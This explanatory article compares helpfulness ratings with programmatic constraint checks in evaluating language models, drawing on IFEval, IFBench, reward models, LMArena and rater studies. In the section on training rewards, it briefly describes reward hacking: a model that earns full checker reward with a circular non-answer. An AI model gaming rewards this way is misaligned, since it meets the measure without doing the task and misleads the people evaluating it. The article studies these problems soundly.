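# When judged helpfulness and faithful instruction following come apart

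## What do helpfulness ratings and constraint checks each measure?

Developers score large language models' responses to instructions, both to compare models and to train them. One common measure is a preference score, an overall number for how good a response is, based on ratings or comparisons by people or other models. Another is constraint satisfaction, where a program checks whether the response meets explicit conditions such as a word limit. The same response can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Since developers train models on both, these conflicts affect what models learn to do.

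Suppose a user writes, "Explain why the Moon has phases. Use at most 50 words and no bullet points." Here are four responses a model might give.

| | Both constraints met | One constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answer** | Sunlight always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon circles Earth each month, we see that lit half from changing angles: none of it at new moon, all of it at full moon, and part of it in between. *(40 words)* | The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon circles Earth over about a month, we see that lit half from changing angles. At new moon the lit half faces away from us, at full moon it faces us, and in between we see a crescent, a half or a bulging shape that astronomers call gibbous. *(59 words)* |
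| **Poor answer** | The Moon has phases because it looks different on different nights of the month. *(14 words)* | • Earth's shadow falls on the Moon. • The shadow moves, so the Moon changes shape. *(14 words, bulleted)* |

The 40-word explanation is what the user asked for. The bulleted answer uses a forbidden format and wrongly attributes the moon's phases to Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses. Almost any scoring method will rank the 40-word explanation above the bulleted answer. The 59-word explanation and the circular answer ("it looks different on different nights") are harder to rank against each other. The 59-word explanation is correct and a little fuller but nine words over the limit, while the circular answer obeys both constraints and explains nothing.

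### The request and its constraints

A prompt can contain a request, which is the task the user wants done, and constraints, which are explicit conditions on the response. "Explain why the Moon has phases" is a request, while "at most 50 words" and "no bullet points" are constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses this division and treats instruction following as successful only if the response gives a substantive answer to the request and meets the constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) also separates the task from the "output constraint", and describes constraints as something users add to get a more useful answer. Many real constraints do serve that purpose, such as a 50-word limit on text that has to fit in a caption box.

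Constraints are also common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that 26.3% of the annotated prompts in one of their main training sets contained explicit constraints unrelated to safety.

Requests and constraints are harder to separate than the Moon example suggests. "Explain it to a five-year-old" changes both what a good explanation would contain and how it should look. Some constraints also conflict with the request, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice.

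### Who gives each verdict

A human rater can judge both helpfulness and whether a response meets a constraint. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues scored each response for overall quality from 1 to 7, and a separate yes/no field on the same form recorded whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. Their guidelines defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. That included answering the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and not rambling. Raters also had to weigh truthfulness and harmlessness, and for borderline cases they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The guidelines did not specify how many points to deduct for a broken word limit. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters, who had not written the prompts, could misjudge what the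 user wanted.

A judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare responses. What it measures depends heavily on the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes one default prompt for comparing two responses and another for grading a single response. Both tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Only the comparison prompt tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions.

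Some researchers deliberately hide the constraints from the judge. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraint from each prompt before GPT-4.1 scored how well the response answered it, so that they could compare answer quality with constraint following. Yoon and colleagues also define "response quality" as how well a response answers the request, scored from 1 to 10, but their judge's template still lists conformity to the constraints among its criteria. A quality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the rater saw the constraints. A judge that receives only "Explain why the Moon has phases" has no reason to mark down the 59-word explanation and might well score it highest.

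A reward model learns from preference data to give each response a single number that predicts how much raters would prefer it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training data as prompts with two responses each, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Researchers can change a judge's criteria by rewriting its prompt, but a reward model of this kind learns its criteria from the examples. If the raters seldom penalised overlong answers, the model has few examples from which to learn to penalise them.

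A checker is a program that decides whether a response satisfies a constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses only constraints that a simple, deterministic program can test. For the Moon prompt, one checker would split the response at the spaces, count the pieces and compare the total with 50. Another would look for lines that begin with a bullet mark. Neither checker uses the request, so, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a response that ignores the request can score as well as one that answers it fully.

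Benchmarks such as IFEval and IFBench turn these verdicts into percentages, which can be calculated per constraint or per response. The four Moon responses face two constraints each and pass six of the eight checks, so constraint satisfaction is 75%. If a response earns credit only when it meets both its constraints, the figure is 50%, because two of the four do.

Many constraints can't be checked by a simple program. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. *VerIF* (2025) sorts constraints into hard ones, which code verifies, and soft ones, which a reasoning model judges. A language model can also do all the checking. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt template for scoring one named constraint separately from the overall quality of the writing, with 0 or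 1 for strict conditions and a fraction for matters of degree. A study that uses a language model as a judge may therefore measure either helpfulness or constraint compliance, depending on what the researchers asked the model to score.

### Comparisons, ratings and the Bradley-Terry formula

Raters and judges either score a single response (absolute rating) or pick the better of two responses to the same prompt (pairwise comparison). Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss subtle differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of verdict on the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They observe that two responses can each earn a 3 on a five-point helpfulness scale even though one is preferable. To bring out such differences,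 they gave annotators no option to call two responses equally good.

If two responses both exceed the word limit, a checker can fail both, but a comparison still produces a winner and keeps no record of the violation. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could declare neither response valid, but only when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses and $r$ is the reward:

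$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. Suppose a reward model scores the 59-word explanation 2.0 and the 40-word explanation 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the longer explanation about 73% of the time.

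Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The scale has no natural zero, and no point on it means "acceptable" or "constraint met". Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero, which they did by shifting the rewards so that the responses their contractors wrote averaged 0.

The probability is also a poor measure of how strongly anyone feels. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that one response beats another, not the extent of the preference. A figure of 73% is equally consistent with every rater finding the choice close and leaning towards the longer text, and with 27% of raters treating the word limit as absolute while the rest ignore it.

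Suppose further that the gap of 1.0 combines 1.5 points for the fuller explanation with a 0.5-point deduction for the nine extra words. If raters cared more about the limit and deducted 2.0 points instead, the gap would become −0.5 and the predicted share would fall to 38%. In an overall score like this, extra quality can make up for a broken constraint, depending on how much weight raters give each, and nobody can work out those weights from the final score. A word-limit checker fails a 51-word response however good it is.

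### From verdicts to training rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on human comparisons of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that earn higher rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it defines the reward by how much more probable a response has become than it was under the reference model.

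Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, a response earns a fixed reward if it passes the program's correctness check and zero otherwise. IF-RLVR applies this method to instruction following, with constraint checkers providing the reward.

Yoon and colleagues define the IF-RLVR reward for a prompt with several constraints as the share of constraints that the response satisfies. Under that rule, the 40-word explanation of the Moon's phases earns 1, the 59-word explanation earns 0.5, and the circular answer earns 1. This leaves room for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to stand for.

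The name of a training method does not always indicate which signal it uses. Pyatkin and colleagues also built DPO pairs from checker verdicts, where the preferred response met every constraint and the rejected response failed at least one. On the Moon prompt, that procedure could teach a model to favour the circular answer over the 59-word explanation without using any human preferences.

### Three causes of disagreement

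When a checker passes the circular answer and a rater gives it 2 out of 7, both are correct, because the checker tested length and format while the rater looked for an explanation. If a rater scores the 59-word explanation highly and the checker fails it, the result is harder to interpret and has three possible causes.

The rater may have missed the violation. Few people count words, and a 59-word response looks much like a 50-word one. Even a capable judge can't detect the violation of a constraint it never received.

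The rater may also have seen the violation and forgiven it. In their guidelines, Ouyang and colleagues tell raters to make trade-offs between criteria and use their best judgment. A rater might reasonably decide that a clearer account of the crescent and gibbous phases justifies exceeding the limit by nine words. Whether the user would agree depends on why they set the limit.

The remaining possibility is that the checker is wrong or tested something the user did not care about. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with the sentence "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks break a simple text match, and the program fails a response that complied. Their more lenient test also tries the response with its first or last line removed, so it can pass a response that is too long. A checker can also accurately enforce a limit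 the user did not mean literally, as when someone types "50 words" and means "keep it short". Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints may sometimes seem unnatural or contrived, because they used only ones that a program can verify.

A rating form with a separate field for constraints helps distinguish these causes. A rater who marks the 59-word explanation as within the limit has missed the violation. A rater who marks it as over the limit but still gives it 6 out of 7 has forgiven the violation. If a rater counts carefully and finds that the response complied, the program needs fixing.

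Reward models don't fill in a rating form, so researchers have to build the distinction into the test. For the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used checkers to assemble sets of four responses, one that met the constraint and three that broke it. They then confirmed by hand that following the constraint had not made the compliant response worse in other ways. If a reward model ranks one of the other three highest, it is therefore probably not because the constraint lowered the quality of the compliant response. Neither a rating form nor this kind of test can identify a user who didn't care much about the constraint, because that would require asking the user.

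## How do benchmarks check constraints by program, and when are the checks wrong?

Most programmatic tests of instruction following are based on IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word counts, required keywords, JSON output and a ban on commas. The researchers wrote each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request. They then used a language model to discard illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

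### What a checker receives and returns

An IFEval checker needs the response, a label for the type of constraint, and the values to test. Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *AM-Thinking-v1*, print one such input from the training of a reasoning model. The prompt requests tips for managing stress during a pandemic and sets two constraints:

| Constraint in the prompt | Label | Values |
|---|---|---|
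| "at least 3 bullet points" | `detectable_format:number_bullet_lists` | `num_bullets: 3` |
| "less than 100 words" | `length_constraints:number_words` | `num_words: 100`, `relation: less than` |

The checker returns true or false for each label. An 80-word response with three bullets passes both checks, while a 120-word response with three bullets fails only the length check.

This example also seems to contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues define the bullet constraint as "exactly N" bullet points, and its values have no field for "at least". A response with four bullets would do what the user asked, but a checker that applies the IFEval definition would fail it. The program would be working as designed, so only someone who compared the prompt with the values would notice the problem.

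### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval scores each response in two ways. Strict scoring tests the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also tests seven edited versions, which drop the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. A constraint passes loose scoring if any of the eight versions satisfies it. This is meant to keep responses from failing because of opening lines such as "Sure, here it is:" or closing lines such as "Hope it helps."

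Suppose a model answers three prompts that contain five constraints between them:

| Prompt | Constraint | What the model wrote | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tips | Exactly 3 bullets | 3 bullets | Pass | Pass |
| Stress tips | Under 100 words | 80 words | Pass | Pass |
| City data | Entire output in JSON | "Sure, here it is:", then valid JSON | Fail | Pass |
| Moon phases | At most 50 words | 52 words, the last line being "Hope it helps." | Fail | Pass |
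| Moon phases | No commas | Commas throughout | Fail | Fail |

The per-constraint figure, called instruction-level accuracy, is 40% under strict scoring and 80% under loose scoring. The per-response figure, called prompt-level accuracy, is 33% under strict scoring and 67% under loose scoring. The same responses therefore have four scores, and a reported "IFEval score" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which one it is.

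Both extra passes under loose scoring in this example are doubtful. The user wanted the entire output in JSON, and a parser will fail at the opening line. The Moon answer is two words over the limit, whatever its last line contains. Loose scoring also checks each constraint separately, so a response can pass one constraint with its first line removed and another with its last line removed, even if no single version satisfies both.

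In the original 2023 results, GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy was 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, a difference of 13 prompts. These percentages don't show how many of the 13 responses were compliant but failed strict scoring because of a stray asterisk, and how many were real violations that loose scoring accepted.

### From IFEval to IFBench

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated the best models. Some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and GPT-5 scored 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Scores were this high partly because developers had trained models for the test. Pyatkin and colleagues note that developers usually improve this skill by generating training examples aimed at it, and that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B built theirs from IFEval's own list of constraints,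 which has only 25 types, few enough for a model to practise them all.

Pyatkin and colleagues responded in 2025 with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types. They collected some constraints from users of language models, wrote others by hand, and kept those that a short Python function could test. One requires twice as many statements as questions. They added the constraints to user requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, using only requests that the public release had left out. Annotators then confirmed that each constraint suited its request.

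Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. More recently, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on it in *COMPLEXIF*. Under strict prompt-level scoring, Gemma 4 31B scored highest at 51.0% and Qwen3.5 4B lowest at 28.3%. With 300 prompts, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way.

These figures probably understate what the best models can do. Xu and colleagues ran all seven models with reasoning turned off. On their own benchmark, turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. They also tested no closed models on IFBench. On their own benchmark, which includes 54 of the 58 IFBench constraint types, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.3% of the single-constraint tasks, compared with 38.6% for Gemma 4 31B. Neither comparison included newer closed models, such as Claude Fable 5 and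 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores to overfitting, meaning that models have learned IFEval's 25 familiar constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. But they also chose the IFBench constraints to be difficult, so some of the gap must come from difficulty.

### Rewording, conversations and sections

IFEval++ is a cleaner test of overfitting that keeps IFEval's constraint types and changes the details. Dong and colleagues expanded each of the 541 IFEval prompts into ten versions. Some reword the prompt, some add an extra constraint that doesn't count towards the score, and others change the task or a value, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for an original prompt only if it passes all ten versions. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%, the smallest relative drop among 46 models,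 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by more than half.

Some of that drop would occur even with ten identical prompts if a model's responses vary from run to run. But in a pilot with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied only the requested word count, in steps of ten, and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail.

Users also add constraints as a conversation goes on. Xu and colleagues' benchmark, ComplexIF, contains 1,245 program-checked conversations, each with four to ten user messages and up to three constraints stated at different points. The model writes only the final response, which has to satisfy all the constraints. To remove impossible tasks, the researchers kept a conversation only if a strong model passed every check in at least one of eight attempts.

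The 14 models Xu and colleagues tested passed on average 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 48.4%. Longer conversations were no harder, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. This may not hold far beyond ten messages, since Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark in which accuracy falls over 50 messages.

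In LIFT-Bench, from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a document from an outline, and most constraints apply to only one section. One task, on the ice hockey world championships, requires the history section to be in German and to contain the word "tournament" at least three times. German text elsewhere in the document wouldn't count. The benchmark uses both programs and a language model that judges content. Its score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so it can't be compared with the all-or-nothing scores above.

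GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on documents with section-level constraints and 0.71 on tasks whose constraints covered the whole response, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the number of constraints doesn't explain the drop. Contradictory constraints might explain some of it. The software that generates the constraints avoids certain clashes when it creates each type, but no step compares all of a task's constraints with one another.

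### The arithmetic of satisfying everything

Suppose a response has to meet ten constraints and a model meets each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that breaking one constraint makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance of meeting all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Pass rate for each constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints |
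|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

To satisfy all ten constraints 95% of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the assumption that constraints pass or fail independently. The test covered 15 models and 36 constraint types, with between one and twelve constraints per prompt. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva calculated the correlation between the pass/fail results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always pass or fail together. The average was 0.067, close to independence. Most exceptions were pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which sentences must begin with given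 letters, because a response with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both.

Vasileva's overall averages appear to contradict this. With eight constraints, models met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, but if the constraints were met independently, a 40.7% rate would give less than 0.1% for all eight. Averaging over strong and weak models can produce such a gap by itself. If one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, the average is 50%, which would suggest a 25% chance of meeting two. But the first model would meet both constraints 81% of the time and the second 1%, for an average of 41%.

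Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each model separately. All 14 models met every constraint in a task more often than they would if failures were independent, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, met 60.5% of the individual constraints in three-constraint tasks. If failures were independent, it would meet all three 22% of the time, but it did so 31.6% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every constraint hard to meet, so that failures collect in the same responses. The IFEval++ results show a similar pattern. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each of the ten versions, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, but Dong and colleagues measured 78%.

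So 60% is somewhat too low if the 95% comes from prompts with ten constraints. If it comes from prompts with a single constraint, 60% could be much too high, because in Vasileva's data each constraint became harder to meet as others were added. On average, each added constraint multiplied the pass rate for individual constraints by 0.922. Claude 4.7 Opus declined most slowly, with a factor of 0.977. Even at that rate, a model that meets single constraints 95% of the time would meet each of ten about 77% of the time, and its chance of meeting all ten would be 7% if the constraints were independent.

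Xu and colleagues found no such decline between one and three constraints. Their filter for solvable tasks may have removed the hardest combinations, and one to three constraints is a short range for detecting a gradual effect.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Published error rates for constraint checkers are scarce. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) includes a small audit in which people labelled responses without seeing the program's result. Eighteen of the 19 audited checkers agreed with the human labels every time. The other, which tested whether a response named at least two sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses. Another checker had originally counted the marker that opens a code block as a short title, but the researchers fixed this before calculating the final figures.

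These results are encouraging, but each checker was tested on only 15 to 31 responses. A checker that misjudges one response in ten would still make no errors on a sample of 15 about a fifth of the time.

Larger audits exist for programs that compare an answer with a reference solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes one that examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% should have passed. These were usually correct answers written in a different language, layout or notation. That rate doesn't apply to constraint checkers such as word counters, which have no reference answer to match, but formatting can also make constraint checkers reject correct responses. The IFBench checker for nested bullet points fails any response that uses an asterisk for another purpose, such as bold text. Xu and colleagues left that constraint out of ComplexIF.

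A check's verdict can also change when maintainers revise its code. After Xu and colleagues updated their checkers to the latest IFBench version, the stored reference responses for three ComplexIF tasks no longer passed. Two papers that report IFBench scores may therefore have used slightly different tests.

A check can also be wrong because the program scores the wrong text. Vasileva instructed models to put their answers between tags, and the program scored the whole response when the tags were missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags only 47% of the time, so its reasoning could end up in the scored text and push a compliant answer over a word limit. Vasileva reasonably counts missing tags as a failure to follow instructions, but this is a different failure from writing too many words.

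### Disputed words and false passes

Some verdicts depend on definitions that the user never gave. A program that splits text at spaces counts nine words in "The Moon's well-known phases don't come from Earth's shadow." One that counts unbroken runs of letters finds 13, because it splits "well-known" at the hyphen and "Moon's," "don't" and "Earth's" at the apostrophe. With a limit of ten words, the two programs would return opposite verdicts. Each would give the same verdict every time, but that consistency doesn't show which definition the user had in mind.

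In one ComplexIF case, the user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence became the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the checker failed it. Xu and colleagues treat this as a lapse in precise control, but a reader might accept it because "sea" is the first half of the compound.

False passes are harder to find, since researchers have less reason to inspect a response that passed. Vasileva looked for them with 444 prompts that no response could satisfy, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". Any response that passed every check would have exposed an error, and none did. This test can't support Vasileva's claim that the checkers are "airtight", because if one checker wrongly passed a response and the other correctly failed it, the prompt would still fail and the error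 would go unnoticed.

A correct pass may also be weak evidence that a model follows instructions well. In one IFEval prompt, the question is who built the first artificial ice rink, and the limit is 486 words. The sample answer is about a dozen words long, so almost any sensible response would meet the limit.

### Constraints that programs leave out

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, object that many easily measured constraints have little to do with real use, such as IFEval's requirement that words in capital letters appear a given number of times. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, combines up to 20 constraints of the kind a company might set for a marketing email, such as sentences of no more than 25 words. A program can check sentence length but can't readily check other constraints on the list, such as supporting every claim with a reason or avoiding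 contradictions.

Xu and colleagues based the second part of ComplexIF on human-written criteria covering matters such as tone, persona and audience. Programs could check 2,044 of its 10,003 criteria, and language-model judges assessed the remaining 80%. These figures don't estimate the share that programs could check in ordinary prompts, because Xu and colleagues designed this part around requirements that are difficult to program.

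The 14 models met 90.6% of these criteria, compared with 37.5% of the IFBench constraints in the program-checked part. Judges' verdicts account for most of the 90.6%, and judges also make mistakes. But the difference is large enough that a low IFBench score is weak evidence that a model ignores the tone or audience a user asked for.

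## Do people mark down a response that breaks a constraint?

People probably do mark down a response that breaks a constraint, although the evidence on how much is limited. The InstructGPT data from 2022 is an obvious place to look because it includes contractors' separate judgments of a response's quality and whether it met the constraints.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Raters also judged that InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less," more often than GPT-3 did.

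This pattern would appear if raters penalised broken constraints, but it could also appear if they ignored them. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all. When a prompt in French requested a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts. Such a response is poor by any standard and will also break many constraints. Teaching a model to attempt the task would therefore raise both figures, even if raters didn't care about word limits. Researchers would have to compare responses that are equally good apart from the broken constraint to isolate the penalty.

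Ouyang and colleagues report that, even after training on preferences, InstructGPT performed worse when a prompt contained several constraints, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when it had to write a summary in a set number of sentences. Raters may not have penalised these failures enough, or the model may have been unable to do better.

### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

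Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, came closer to measuring the penalty. They collected 900 outputs, 180 from each of four language models and 180 from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
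- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to meet "any formatting or length requirements from the prompt"
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. These raters never saw the list of errors, so nothing in their instructions drew attention to format or length.

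Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the overall score. Six of the ten types had an effect, and the four that didn't were the rarest. Formatting errors were the fifth most common, so they must be among the six. Refusals lowered scores the most, and by much more than factual errors, which were about three times as common.

So people who were free to use their own criteria did give lower scores to outputs that others had flagged for format or length. The size of the penalty is harder to pin down, partly because of how Lasso works. To avoid fitting noise, it pulls every estimate towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. In the usual version of the method, if the error types are unrelated to one another, the pull is

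$$\frac{\alpha}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs with the error and $\alpha$ is a setting that Hosking and colleagues fixed at 0.01. The rarer the error, the stronger the pull:

| Error type | Outputs with the error | Approximate points removed from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 17 of 900 | 0.54 |
| Formatting or length | 23 of 900 | 0.40 |
| Factual error | 54 of 900 | 0.18 |

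On these assumptions, a formatting error that really lowered the rating by 0.4 points on the five-point scale would have appeared to have no effect. Since formatting errors did have a measurable effect, the real penalty was probably larger than the estimate. But the estimate depends on only about 23 outputs, so a few unusual ones could change it considerably.

Many of those 23 cases may not involve a broken constraint. Prompts in one of the three sets had the form "Can you tell me how to...?", and those in another consisted of a news article followed by "Generate a summary:". Neither form includes a word limit or a format. A crowdworker who flagged a formatting error there was probably reacting to an unstated expectation, such as a summary being short. Refusals also make the figures harder to interpret. In a follow-up experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that when models refused more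 often, crowdworkers also flagged more formatting errors, since a refusal doesn't look like the requested text.

The models were also from 2023 and included Falcon 40B and MPT 30B. Their failures were probably cruder than those of a current model that writes a polished explanation but runs nine words over the limit. The study therefore can't show how raters treat a small violation in a good answer.

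The follow-up experiment gives some evidence on whether people notice formatting errors when asked to look for them. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 outputs and compared the error rates they found with those reported by crowdworkers. In responses written in the models' normal style, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% and the researchers in 20.3%. Crowdworkers reported formatting errors in 3.2%, while the researchers found none. When the models wrote in four other styles, the crowdworkers' rate for formatting errors was either higher than the researchers' or within half a percentage point of it. Crowdworkers thus missed most factual errors but showed no general tendency to under-report formatting errors. However, the two groups may have flagged different outputs, and few of the prompts would have required counting words.

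Asking people to check for errors also changes how they score responses. The crowdworkers who did so gave overall scores too, and almost every type of error correlated more strongly with their scores than with the other group's. InstructGPT's contractors filled in yes/no fields for each response before ranking the responses, so they may have given more weight to the listed failures than ordinary users would.

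### What voters on LMArena reward

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has far more data, and it is much more recent. Visitors enter a prompt, receive responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site also has a leaderboard for instruction following, but it may not settle whether people mark down a response that breaks a constraint.

LMArena's instruction-following leaderboard doesn't check whether responses followed the instructions. According to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, a category leaderboard uses the same ranking method as the overall one but includes only the conversations in that category. A high rank for instruction following therefore means that people liked the model's responses when the prompt contained instructions. If a voter overlooks a 50-word limit and chooses a response that exceeds it, that vote counts like any other.

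A language model selects the prompts for the category, sometimes wrongly. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, only 57% of the prompts that an older classifier selected belonged there. A newer classifier raised this to 89%, but it misses about 30% of the prompts that belong.

LMArena also publishes rankings with "style control", which LMSYS (2024), the group that launched the site, designed to adjust for response length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar adjustment on a rival leaderboard, which also accounts for loading time. These adjustments help separate style from substance, but they don't account for whether the user requested or banned a bulleted list. When a user asks for a list and votes for the response that provides one, style control may attribute part of that vote to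 a general liking for lists.

That general liking is strong. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to break down the difference between two responses into recognisable features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. With length held constant, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted win rate on LMArena by 19 points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

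When a user writes "no bullet points", a rater who overlooks those words will often prefer the response that breaks the constraint. Movva and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because their features come from the responses alone. Including the prompt didn't improve their predictions. That could suggest that few votes depended on stated constraints, but the numerical summaries of text they used probably capture exact word counts poorly. Movva and colleagues also suggest that responses often reveal what the prompt requested, as when one begins by mentioning the user's travel budget.

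In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4o read each prompt with its two responses and listed reasons the voter might have preferred the winner. It cited clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. "Follows instructions" was one of the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of cases, but it ranked below the top seven and appeared in at most 5.2%.

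Voters may care about constraints even though the figure is only between 1% and 5%, because following a constraint can decide a vote only if the prompt contains one and exactly one of the responses breaks it. Many prompts contain no constraint, and often both models comply or both fail. GPT-4o also guessed the reasons for the votes. In a check with 50 other people, more than 70% of answers agreed with GPT-4o's reason, but those people had not cast the original votes. If GPT-4o failed to notice that a response was too long, it would have explained the vote in some other way.

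People and AI judges also differ in what they reward. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared human choices on 27,734 pairs of responses with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. People and models agreed about 70% of the time. Compared with people, the models were more favourable to concrete, measurable advice and refusals of harmful requests, and less favourable to flexibility and uncertainty. The features behind these findings again come from differences between responses, so they don't show whether people or models are stricter about a stated word limit.

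A more direct test would be to run constraint checkers on LMArena conversations, select the pairs in which only one response complied, and see how often that response won. Researchers would then know which votes involved a violation, though they would still need to account for differences in answer quality.

### Asking raters about the constraint itself

People can be very consistent when researchers name a constraint and ask whether a response meets it. Purpura and colleagues had two experts judge whether each of 250 responses met one specified constraint, and report an agreement of 0.94. These constraints were the less mechanical ones in their benchmark, which a language model otherwise judged. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of their preferences. The two figures may not use the same measure of agreement, but they suggest that judging a named constraint is easier than choosing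 the best response overall.

Scoring helpfulness and constraint following separately can also reveal a gap that a single score would hide. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, three linguists rated 200 prompt-response pairs on five-point scales. GPT-4o with ordinary prompting averaged 4.15 for helpfulness but 3.21 for following constraints. The linguists evidently found many of its responses useful despite the violations.

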